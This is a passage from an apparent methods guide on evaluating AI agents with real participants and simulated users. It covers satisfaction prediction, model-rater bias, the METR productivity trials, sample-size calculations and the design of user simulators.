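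Small labelling errors can change H a lot. In one of the printed sessions, only four messages took initiative, three from the user and one from the agent, which gives an H of 0.81. If the agent's message had been labelled as not taking initiative, H would have been 0. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, assigned the labels. Its agreement with two human annotators on 60 messages averaged 0.425, on the same kind of chance-corrected scale as PARADISE's κ. That is only moderate agreement, so H is better suited to averages over many sessions than to judging a single one.

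An even split is not always better. In the sessions with real users, travel planning had the most even split (initiative entropy H = 0.88), but data analysis (H = 0.74) had the highest satisfaction. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but one possible reason is that in data analysis the agent wrote and ran most of the code while people thought of new questions to ask about the data, a division that suited both. An agent could also make the split more even by asking the user pointless questions. Initiative entropy is therefore useful for describing how two versions of an agent differ, but it is a poor training target.

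### What people do with the agent's output

Initiative entropy covers only messages, but much of what people do with an agent's work happens outside the chat. Kolab recorded this activity in 115 hours of screen recordings from 50 participants in 40 occupations, including attorneys, architects and audio engineers. Each participant recorded two sessions of at least an hour, working on problems from their own job and producing something concrete. They used Claude, mostly the Sonnet 5.5 model, and could also use other AI tools.

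Two annotators labelled 692 responses to agent output:

| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted unchanged | 456 | 65.9% |
| Modified | 132 | 19.1% |
| Rejected | 104 | 15.0% |

An architect, for example, asked Claude for a room layout and then rebuilt the walls in the design program Revit, keeping the parts they liked and fixing how people would move between the lobby and storage. The annotators labelled this "modified". Someone with only the chat log would have seen Claude deliver the layout, but not the architect's changes.

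These labels show what people did but don't measure whether they were right to do it. Someone may adopt a paragraph because it is good or because they didn't check it. In legal work, participants modified 41% of the output, about twice the share in any other field. Claude may have been worse at legal drafting, or lawyers may be more careful. The annotation guidelines also reserve "rejected" for explicit rejections, so the 15% may leave out work that people silently ignored.

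The recordings also show when people turned to the agent. Some participants spread their interactions evenly, while others worked alone for long stretches and then had a burst of exchanges. People who said they usually have a clear plan before using AI worked alone for longer at the start of each step (a correlation of 0.53). Participants' rhythms were fairly similar in their two sessions (0.59), which suggests that rhythm is partly a personal habit. If different people test two agents, a difference in rhythm may therefore come from the people rather than the agents.

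Satisfaction ratings tended to be lower in sessions where the person and the agent worked at the same time more often (ρ = −0.24). The correlation is modest and may not be causal, since a slow or failing agent could lead to both more parallel work and lower ratings. One sound designer waited almost 20 minutes for Claude to analyse a promotional video, and had finished most of the work they hadn't delegated by then. They rated the collaboration on that step 1 out of 5. In Collaborative Gym, most people preferred working in parallel to taking turns.

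### Whether a model can supply the user's verdict

Because so few users leave ratings, a model that could predict them by watching a session would be useful. Kolab tests this by giving models the recording of a single step, about 15 minutes long on average, and asking them to predict the professional's rating. In its October 2026 results, the rank correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction was 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, which was tested on a subset of 276 steps.

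Gemini's predictions were useless for finding bad sessions. It predicted an average of 4.83 for steps that people had rated 1, and 4.95 for steps they had rated 5. Its average error was 0.69 points, about the same as the 0.68 that comes from guessing 5 every time. Average error is uninformative when most ratings are near the top of the scale, so evaluators should ask for a rater's correlation with people and its error on the low ratings.

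A chat log was no better as a source, with correlations of 0.11 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.08 for Gemini. Gemini's correlation rose to 0.27 when it received a diagram of who did what and in which order, but the research team had to reconstruct these diagrams largely by hand.

Models were better at recognising what people did. When the recording included the person's reaction, GPT-6 Astra's labels of "adopted", "modified" or "rejected" had an F1 score of 0.71. F1 combines the share of each label's cases that a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. Always answering "adopted" would score 0.27. A model rater may therefore be more useful for counting visible events, such as rejected drafts, than for judging how the user felt about them.

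Chen and colleagues also found that methods that use a language model to predict satisfaction from a conversation worked poorly on agent sessions. They predicted satisfaction better by training simpler statistical models on 15 features, including the user's tone, whether the agent had followed instructions and whether it had submitted code near the end of the session. This approach still needs ratings from real users for training.

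### Satisfied readers and failed tasks

Before an agent has real users, many developers run several candidates with simulated customers, have a model rate the conversations, and release the candidate with the highest rating. Bodhwani and colleagues tested this procedure against actual success on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench.

The three human readers' satisfaction ratings contained almost no information about whether a conversation had succeeded. They rated 40 of the 150 conversations at least 5 out of 7, and 23 of those 40 (57.5%) had failed, compared with 57.3% of all 150. Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced the readers' ratings well, with a correlation of 0.85. Developers often treat this kind of agreement as proof that a model rater works, but here it doesn't show that the model can tell whether a conversation succeeded.

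The clearest example is an agent that Bodhwani and colleagues weakened by stopping it after a few steps. It never completed a task, but its conversations averaged 4.64, the highest score of any badly weakened agent, because each message seemed helpful until the conversation stopped.

The readers who rated the simulated conversations were outsiders with nothing at stake, and a real customer might have noticed more. Asking the simulated customers for ratings wouldn't solve this, since they tend to be more lenient than real customers.

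A model rater's approval was a more reliable sign of success when the model saw more than the messages. Bodhwani and colleagues used two prompts to have a model rate conversations from 25 agent configurations. Overall, 40.2% of the conversations had failed. With the first prompt, the model played a shopper and saw only the messages, and 32.7% of the conversations it rated as satisfying had failed. With the second, it played a supervisor and also saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and 20.0% of the conversations it approved had failed. An evaluator who wants a verdict on success should give the rater the tool calls, but should still expect some approvals to be wrong.

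The supervisor's ratings put the 25 configurations in nearly the same order as their actual success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A high correlation is easier to reach when success rates vary widely, and these ranged from 28% to 87%. Developers usually have to choose between agents that are much closer. Among the 87 pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the ratings put the worse agent ahead in 27, or 31% (95% confidence interval 12% to 50%). For pairs further apart, this happened less than 1% of the time.

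Some of those 27 errors may come from noise in the success rates rather than from the rater. Most of the success rates had a standard error of three or four points, so the true order of a close pair was often uncertain. Averaging the ratings of four models also produced 27 errors. The error rate fell to about 15% when pairs were ranked only if the gap in their ratings was larger than chance would explain, but this left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

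The choice of rater can also favour one company's agents. Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher ratings than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger (on the seven-point scale) for Claude agents than for others. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to raters preferring models from their own family. The comparison can't show which rater was inaccurate, and both gave their highest ratings to three OpenAI configurations that ranked only third, seventh and ninth by actual success. If a release depends on reaching a fixed rating, the developer should at least check the result with a rater from another company. To choose between two good agents, a developer would do better to spend the money on ratings from real users than on a fifth model as a rater.

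## Designing a study with real people

Evaluators have to settle the tasks, the participants, the order of the agents and the number of sessions before recruiting anyone, because few can afford to run a study with people twice. Careful analysis can't fix a study that gave people unsuitable tasks or always showed them the same agent first.

### Whose task it is

In role-play, the evaluator gives each participant a part, such as a traveller with a fixed budget who can't leave before eleven. Everyone then has the same goal, and a program can check the result against an answer key, as in the human studies that use τ-bench tasks. But participants have to act on preferences they don't hold, and a wrong booking doesn't affect them. Some will also paste the whole instruction into their first message.

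Offering a list of tasks lets people pick a city they would like to visit or a subject they know, while the evaluator still controls the materials and the scoring. Participants should choose before they learn which agent they will get. Otherwise they might save the hardest tasks for the agent they expect to be better.

Participants who bring their own work know it well and care about the result. But every task is different and none has an answer key, so the evaluator has to rely on time taken, independent reviewers or the participant's own verdict. AI can also change what counts as a task. A developer with an agent may split one job into three small ones and seem three times as productive. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, prevented this by having developers list their tasks before a simulated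 coin flip decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

Role-play is good enough for comparing how well two agents follow a refund policy, but a study meant to show that an agent saves professionals time needs to have them do their own work, or something very close to it.

### Who takes part

Crowd workers are quick to recruit and suit tasks that anyone can do, such as changing a flight, but judging a contract clause needs a lawyer. Professionals bring the knowledge that a team needs to outperform the agent alone, but they are scarce and cost more. Existing users have real needs and know the product, though a sample of them leaves out the people who gave up on it.

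Participants' experience can change the result as well as the quality of the data. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The same tools might have helped newcomers to the code. An evaluator should ask participants beforehand how well they know the task and how much they have used AI, and report both.

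People who have never used an agent need some practice before the measured sessions, or the study will mostly measure how fast they learn the interface. In one study, only 44% of the developers had used Cursor, the AI code editor they were given, so the researchers trained the developers live and checked that each could prompt it, accept its changes and undo them.

### One agent or several, and in what order

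If each person meets only one agent, nothing from an earlier session can affect the result, but differences between people add noise to the comparison. If each person meets two, the evaluator can compare the agents within the same person, which removes much of that noise. The risk is that the first session affects the second:

- Learning: after planning one trip, people know which details to mention, so the second agent has an easier job.
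- Fatigue: people get tired or bored, so the second agent gets shorter answers and less checking.
- Carry-over: someone whose first agent invented a hotel may check everything the second one proposes.

Randomising the order, so that half the participants start with each agent, spreads learning and fatigue evenly over both agents. It doesn't fully deal with carry-over, because a bad agent may affect the session after it more than a good agent does. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the agents on first sessions only, although this discards half the data. Since nobody can approach the same task fresh twice, each person needs two comparable tasks, and the evaluator should vary which task is done with which agent.

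A study that compares an agent with no agent can also start by testing everyone without AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, a registered study protocol, all participants write a first research proposal without AI, and only the treatment group may use AI in the second round. The first round measures each person's initial skill, and the control group's second round shows how much people improve through practice alone.

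Reputation can affect ratings too, since someone who has read that a model is the best available may forgive its mistakes. Masking the names, by calling the agents "A" and "B" in an identical interface, reduces this effect. A recognisable writing style can still reveal the model, and asking participants at the end which model they think they used helps detect this. Masking is impossible when a study compares working with AI to working without it, but graders can still assess the work without knowing which participants used AI.

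### How many people

Suppose that one agent succeeds in 60% of conversations and another in 70%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. If every conversation comes from a different person, the number needed for each agent is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

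The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The other terms are the variances of the two success rates and the square of the difference between them. Because the difference is squared, small differences take many conversations to detect. Telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,466 conversations per agent.

Most studies ask each person for several conversations. These are not independent, because someone who explains things clearly will tend to succeed in all of them. With m conversations per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of conversations rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. For four conversations per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3, so each agent needs about 459 conversations from 115 people, or 230 people for both agents.

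This calculation assumes that each person talks to only one agent. If everyone has two conversations with each agent, the correlation helps, because a clear speaker raises both agents' success rates and the effect cancels out when they are compared. The study then needs about 318 conversations per agent from 159 people in total, assuming the correlation is the same within and across agents. A pilot can give a rough value for the correlation. The evaluator should also recruit extra people to replace those who drop out, and write down the main measure and the rules for excluding sessions before seeing any results.

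### Tasks are a sample too

The formula treats people as a sample from a larger population but doesn't account for the choice of tasks. If a study uses ten airline tasks, adding participants makes the comparison between agents more precise for those ten tasks, but it doesn't show which agent is better at airline tasks in general.

Suppose the second agent's lead averages 10 percentage points but varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points. With ten tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives the measured lead a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points, however many people take part. The study above would then have about a 40% chance of detecting the lead, instead of 80%. With 50 tasks, the chance would be about two in three.

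It is usually better to have a few people do each of many tasks than to have many people do each of a few tasks. In the analysis, a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that accounts for variation between people and between tasks, gives a more accurate margin of error than treating every conversation as independent.

### What sixteen people can show

Many studies of collaboration are far smaller than these calculations suggest they should be. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that runs the work and calls on the person for specific things, such as a preference, a judgment or permission. In the comparison version, the person led and called on the AI. Both versions used GPT-4o, which was already old when the study appeared in February 2026.

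The researchers recruited 33 people and excluded one because of system errors. Sixteen planned trips and the other 16 wrote story outlines. Each person used both versions for 15 minutes, on different tasks. The researchers balanced the order of the versions and which version was used for which task. The day before, participants had practised on a trial system with the same interface.

A program measured planning accuracy by checking the itineraries against the task's constraints. Average accuracy rose from 72.66% to 86.72%. The paired test gave t = 3.58 and p = 0.003, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. These figures imply a wide 95% confidence interval for the gain, from about 6 to 22 percentage points.

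A paired study of 16 people can detect a large effect, and this one probably did. With this much variation between people, the true gain had to be about 12 points or more for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An estimated gain below about 8 points would not have been statistically significant. Because only large estimates reach significance in small studies, those that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

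A null result from so few people would also have meant little. Mental effort was lower with the Human Tool version in both tasks, but the difference was significant only for stories (p = 0.016, compared with 0.080 for trips). That doesn't show that the agent reduced effort only for stories. Tang and colleagues gave participants several questionnaires and, with few exceptions, report only the significant results, so the results may look more consistent than they were.

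Apart from its limited sample size, the study can't show how much of the gain came from calling on people at the right moments, because the Human Tool version also followed guidelines on encouragement, humour and step-by-step guidance. Each person planned only two trips. Some felt "carried along" by the agent, and that feeling could matter more in a project that lasts for weeks.

### The 2025 trial with experienced developers

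Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also had only 16 participants, but collected about 15 tasks from each. The developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects between February and June 2025. The tasks were bug reports, new features and other work they had planned to do anyway, and took two hours on average. The developers could use any AI tools for 136 of the tasks and none for the other 110. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

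Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect. An evaluator who had only asked them how much time AI saved would have reported a clear gain.

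The forecasts also helped correct for chance differences in task difficulty. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the coin flips had assigned AI to slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' forecasts. Adjusting for those forecasts reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%. Asking for a difficulty estimate before randomising takes a minute per task and can remove a good deal of noise.

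The developers also reported their own working times, which is a weakness, although other measures of time gave similar results. The researchers checked screen recordings and found forbidden AI use in 3 of 54. In 16.4% of the recorded tasks that allowed AI, the developer didn't use it. The 19% slowdown is therefore the effect of allowing AI, which isn't quite the same as the effect of using it. Some developers said AI made the work less effortful, so slower sessions may still have been more pleasant.

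The trial remains a good model of how to study people's own work, but its result is dated. The trial tested early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time against applying the result to other settings or later models.

### When people won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' by 4%. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considered the data an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

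The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

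For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI reduces five of them to one hour and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 40 hours to 25, a saving of 37.5%. If the developer holds back from the study three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 28 hours without AI and 22 with it, a saving of only 21%. Randomising those seven tasks can't correct this bias, because the developer held back the other three before randomisation.

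Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI looks too short. Others worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. METR concluded that its estimates probably understate the gain, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

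Higher pay and shorter experiments might persuade more people to accept a period without AI. Assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop them from choosing tasks, but even more of them would refuse. METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) gave every participant the same task, which was to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. It randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

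METR's newest estimate measures something different from the 2025 trial. It compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also comes from a single task on which progress is easy to measure, and the speed-up could be quite different on another. The design is well suited to comparing agents because participants have little reason to refuse and can't hold tasks back.

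| Data | Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | AI allowed or not, own tasks | 16 developers | 19% more time with AI (2% to 39% more) |
| From August 2025 | AI allowed or not, own tasks | 10 returning developers | 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more) |
| From August 2025 | AI allowed or not, own tasks | 47 new developers | 4% less time with AI (15% less to 9% more) |
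| Published November 2026 | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, one fixed task | People working with one of the models | 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 |

Methods that don't use experiments give larger and less certain estimates. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. They cover only work that people chose to give the agent, some of which they might never have done by hand.

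For this reason, a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) asked how much more value people created with AI, not how much time they saved. A researcher may use AI to build a dashboard that would have taken days by hand but is worth much less than days of work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, though METR advises some scepticism about the size of the increase. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times in informal polls in October 2026, and that METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR's caution seems right given the 2025 trial.

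### What to record

Results with people go out of date quickly. *Lessons from an AI-Sprint* describes a three-day experiment in which 22 early-career researchers improved manuscripts with or without AI, using models that newer ones had overtaken by the time the article appeared. It calls for regular events with similar criteria, so that researchers can pool the results. Good records also make it possible to repeat a study with simulated users:

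| Record | Why the repeat needs it |
|---|---|
| The instructions and materials each participant saw | The simulated user should start with the same information |
| What participants knew and wanted at the start | The agent has to obtain this information again |
| The agent's model version, prompt, tools and settings | Any change could alter the results |
| The files or database before and after the session | Both versions need the same start and the same scoring |
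| Every message, edit and tool call, with times | Researchers can compare behaviour as well as success |
| Time limits, abandoned sessions and reasons for stopping | A simulated user may carry on where a person gave up |

When participants bring their own work, what they knew is the hardest of these to record. A transcript contains only what came up in conversation, so a simulated user built from it will lack the preferences that the agent failed to ask about. Asking people to write down their requirements beforehand captures more, but it may prompt them to tell the agent everything at once. A short interview afterwards avoids that, but people may describe what they got as what they had wanted. The simulated sessions should follow soon after the human ones, because a company may withdraw or update the model behind the agent.

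### Consent, pay and privacy

Consent should cover later uses of the data as well as the session. Participants need to know whether researchers will publish their conversations, build simulated users from them or train models on them, and how long they have to withdraw. Researchers can hide an agent's name and still obtain consent if participants know that they are talking to an AI and that they will learn which one afterwards. University studies usually need approval from an ethics board, which Tang and colleagues obtained.

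How participants are paid affects how they behave. A fixed fee rewards them for rushing, while an hourly rate gives them no reason to hurry. This matters when time is the main measure. In role-play, a small bonus for the right outcome gives participants a reason to care whether the agent booked the correct flight. The bonus should not depend on their ratings. Tang and colleagues paid 150 yuan (about $21) for an hour and a half. METR paid its developers much more, but it was asking skilled professionals for many hours of work.

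Screen recordings of real work can capture passwords, client names and messages from colleagues who never agreed to take part. Participants should be able to pause the recording and delete passages before anyone else sees them, and they may need their employer's permission to record. Researchers should also keep names out of the data. The registered protocol described above labels each recording and proposal with the participant's name, but a random code would work just as well, with the list that links codes to names stored separately.

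## Building a simulated user

A simulated user starts with the same things as a participant in a role-play study: a goal, the relevant facts and some guidance on how to behave. In one τ-bench task, which *Lost in Simulation* prints in full, a customer wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with an RGB backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

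### One message at a time

The evaluator's program gives a language model this instruction, rules for playing the customer and, before each message, the conversation so far. The agent may look up the order and check the stock before it answers, but the customer model sees only the answer. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, write the user's message at turn t as

yₜ ~ π(I, S, Hₜ₋₁)

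Here π is the language model, I is what the user knows and wants, S is how the user writes, and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far. The symbol ~ means the model randomly picks its message from a range of likely ones, so two runs can differ. The agent bases its reply on the same conversation but can't see I or S.

The standard τ-bench prompt, which *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reproduces, tells the model playing the customer to write one line at a time, use its own words and not give away the whole instruction at once. If the agent asks for something that isn't in the instruction, the model should say it doesn't know. Without such a limit, models tend to invent facts. In the benchmark *ToolSandbox* (2024), one simulated user's only goal was to postpone a reminder, and it made up the reminder's content when the agent asked about it. Another began acting as the assistant.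 Both errors became less frequent when the prompt listed what the user did and didn't know and included sample dialogues.

In τ-bench, the model playing the customer ends the conversation with a stop signal once it judges that the goal has been met. A wrong judgment can make the agent fail the task. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the model of the same name, describes changing the customer's prompt in two parts of τ²-bench because simulated customers were leaving too early. Under the stricter rule in *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, the simulated client can close the session only when every core goal is met with evidence, such as trading results that trace back to actual dates and prices. This keeps the simulator from approving broken work, but real clients sometimes do approve it, so the rule is better for checking results than for predicting satisfaction.

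### When the user reveals a fact

If an evaluator gives a model the keyboard instruction and adds only "play this customer", the model's first message will probably contain the order number, both items, the features the customer wants and what to do if the right keyboard is out of stock. The agent then only has to check the stock and make the exchange.

Now suppose the customer has to open with a general request and reveal each further fact only when the agent raises it. The customer writes that they want to exchange a couple of things. The agent has to ask which order, which items and what the replacements should be like. If the only clicky keyboard in stock has no backlight, an agent that proposes it and waits for a "yes" will learn that the backlight matters, while an agent that goes ahead without asking will send the wrong keyboard. The facts and the correct outcome are the same as before,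 but the agent now has to draw out the details that the customer previously gave at the start.

The exact rule for what a simulated user may say affects which agents do well. VagueBench, the benchmark in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), releases a fact only when a question precisely matches it. Asking whether the user has "any requirements for your meal" reveals only the occasion, even if the user has other requirements. In *FINCOSMOS*, the user also responds to proposals and objects to any that conflict with what they want, so an agent that learns by making suggestions should do better there than in VagueBench. A maths simulator in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* knows the correct answer, so it can point out a wrong step, but it must never hint at the answer. Models can break any of these rules, so an evaluator should check the simulated user's messages for leaks, as *FINCOSMOS* does.

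Real users reveal less in their first message than a naively prompted simulator does, but more than the strict rule allows. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) divided people's requests to chatbots into separate pieces of information. In conversations of up to six turns, real users conveyed 56% of the pieces in their first message, while two models prompted to play those users conveyed 70% to 77%. The strict rule is a good test of whether an agent asks questions, but it may underestimate the agent's success with people because its simulated user opens with almost nothing. One of the simulators in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) avoids this problem by starting with a real person's opening message and simulating only the later ones.

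Releasing a fact to any agent that asks also rewards agents for asking as many questions as possible. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, make some of the information depend on how the agent behaves. Their simulated users talk to AI companions about personal problems, and their willingness to open up has five levels:

1. At the start, the user shares only surface facts.
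2. A relevant open question, or a natural continuation of the topic, opens the next level.
3. The agent has to reflect the user's feelings accurately, without judging them or rushing into advice.
4. It has to keep this up for at least two exchanges.
5. It also has to respond well when the user shares a feeling. Only then may the user reveal their deepest vulnerabilities.

A lecture lowers the level by one and makes the user guarded about the subject. Some details seem arbitrary. For example, a bland reply at the fourth level sends the user back to the second, a bigger drop than a lecture causes.

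To test the gate, the researchers trained a version of the simulator without telling it which facts belonged behind which level. The ranking of 12 companion systems changed more than it did when they reran the original evaluation with a new random seed, although no system's own score changed detectably. When they instead prompted another company's model to play the user, all the scores rose but the ranking barely changed. So the disclosure rule can affect how agents rank, and the choice of model can affect their scores even when the ranking stays nearly the same. This evidence comes from emotional conversations, where people have reasons to hold back. A customer with an order number usually has no such reason, so a simpler rule is probably enough there.

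### Why an assistant model makes an unnatural user

Prompting an existing assistant model is the easiest way to build a simulated user. It needs no recorded conversations or training, and the evaluator can move to a new task by changing the prompt. But developers train these models to give complete, well-organised and correctly spelled answers. Real users may write less because typing takes effort and they may still be working out what they want. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model simulating a user of a conversational search system wrote polite, fully formed requests averaging 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users.

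Asking the model to write less perfectly doesn't help much. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, told GPT-4o to spread its request over several turns, keep its messages short and make occasional typos. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, still gave GPT-4o's opening messages an average score of 3% for human authorship, compared with 90% for real users' messages.

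Training a model to be an assistant also affects how it behaves as a simulated user. In one test, GPT-4o played a user who asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time, and otherwise tried to answer its own question. In another test, the assistant couldn't answer and suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time. A simulated user has to insist on what they came for rather than be accommodating like an assistant. The smaller GPT-4o mini did better on both tests, with 80% and 89%, so a more capable assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user. These models are old, but newer ones still don't write like people. In Gul and colleagues' October 2026 results, only 10% of the conversations in which GPT-5.6-Sol played the user fooled any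 of three detectors.

### Profiles taken from real conversations

A user profile gives the model a particular person to imitate. Dou and colleagues built theirs from 909 conversations in which 107 people got help from a chatbot with a maths problem or a document. GPT-4o read each conversation and extracted several kinds of information:

- **Knowledge.** For a maths problem, it listed the concepts in the solution and judged whether the student knew each one well, understood it partly, struggled with it or hadn't been introduced to it.
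- **Preferences.** For each type of document, it drew up a list of relevant choices from five conversations. For emails, these included the tone, the greeting and the sign-off. It then recorded what each user preferred.
- **Writing and interaction style.** The researchers began with 21 general attributes, such as grammar and how thoroughly the user answers questions. They then showed GPT-4o ten real conversations next to simulated versions and asked what distinguished them. The final lists had 29 attributes for tutoring and 28 for documents.
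- **Message length.** The profile gives a range based on the person's shortest and longest messages, rounded outwards to multiples of five. A user whose messages ran from 3 to 43 words gets a range of 1 to 45.

The simulator, also GPT-4o, receives the profile with the task and reasons about its next step before writing each message. Its ratings of assistants matched people's ratings more closely than those of a simulator without a profile did. However, each profile describes how a person behaved with one particular assistant. A student may have seemed to struggle with a concept because the assistant explained it badly, and the simulated student will then struggle even with a better assistant. *TRACER* (2026), which simulates customers for a business, reduces this problem by extracting traits only from the early part of a conversation, with the outcome hidden.

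Logs of ordinary chatbot use can supply many more profiles. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) made 7,275 from more than 14,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. GPT-4o turned each person's habits into as many as 15 commands, each with examples from their messages. For instance, a command to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation is followed by places where the person did so. The examples show the model playing the user how far to take each habit, which makes it less likely to turn the person into a caricature.

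To test the profiles, the researchers had GPT-4o replay 600 real conversations with and without them. A model rater then compared each replay with the original on technical knowledge, personality, writing style, ways of sharing information and pacing. The share of matches rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time in both conditions, so the gain came entirely from the other four points, whose average rose from about 7% to 33%. To prevent copying, the researchers removed examples taken from the conversation being replayed, but they kept the commands, so some profiles still contained habits that GPT-4o had observed in that conversation.

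Zhu, Tan and colleagues also show why evaluators should write a simulated user's instructions carefully. Some τ-bench tasks tell the customer to be "extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions such as sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. The researchers call this exaggeration "directive amplification". Part of the benchmark's difficulty came from how dramatically each model acted. When the researchers removed the instructions about behavior from the retail tasks, the agent's average success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, and it rose with all six models that played the customer.

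Real profiles can also interfere with the task. Adding them lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. The researchers interpret this drop as realistic difficulty, but some of it was simulator error. In one task, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling the booking. With a hesitant person's profile, the simulated customer agreed to cancel at the first attempt, so the agent failed the task for doing what the customer had asked. The prompt gave the profile's style "HIGHEST priority", so an evaluator who uses such profiles should probably give the task priority instead and check that the simulated customer still follows its details.

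### Personas made to be less cooperative

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to search for instructions that produce realistic, difficult users. The program receives a task and writes up to ten personas, each a short set of instructions to add to the simulator's prompt. The goal, facts and scoring stay fixed. The program's first version varies terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity.

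The researchers have each persona talk with an agent and measure 19 features of the user's side of the conversation, such as words per turn, how much identifying information the user gives at the start and how often the user objects. A classifier estimates how human the conversation looks. A second score measures whether the personas cover the range of real users, because a program scored only on how human its users seem could keep producing one convincing type. A language model then uses the best and worst conversations to rewrite the program, and the process repeats for up to 70 rounds.

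The surviving instructions are more concrete than "be impatient". One persona leaves the order number out of the opening message, and another answers only one of the agent's questions at a time. In a blind test of 87 conversations, 16 annotators judged the simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the benchmark's default simulator and 80.0% for real people. However, the method needs real conversations from the same kind of task. For customer service, the researchers used the 495 that Zhou and colleagues had collected.

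They also fine-tuned two versions of an agent, one on conversations with the default simulator alone and the other on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture succeeded 36.4% of the time and the other agent 29.5%. The paper reports the relative increase, "+23%". The absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points if the chats were split evenly, so it could easily be chance. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats with the agent trained on the mixture and 18.6% with the other, which is somewhat stronger evidence that the new personas helped. The study is still unusual because it used real people to test whether training with difficult simulated users improves an agent.

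### Training on what users wrote

Naous and colleagues trained a model to write users' messages, rather than telling an assistant model how users behave. They call this "flipping the dialogue", because the model learns to produce the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, as in ordinary training. It was given the conversation so far and a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted. It also had to produce an end signal after the assistant's last reply, so a conversation with four user messages gave five training examples.

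GPT-4o wrote the summaries for about 384,000 WildChat conversations, and the researchers used about 344,000 of these conversations for training. The summaries were general because a model that receives every detail tends to repeat it. Training worked better from a base model, which has learned from ordinary text, than from a model already trained as an assistant. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, has 8 billion parameters.

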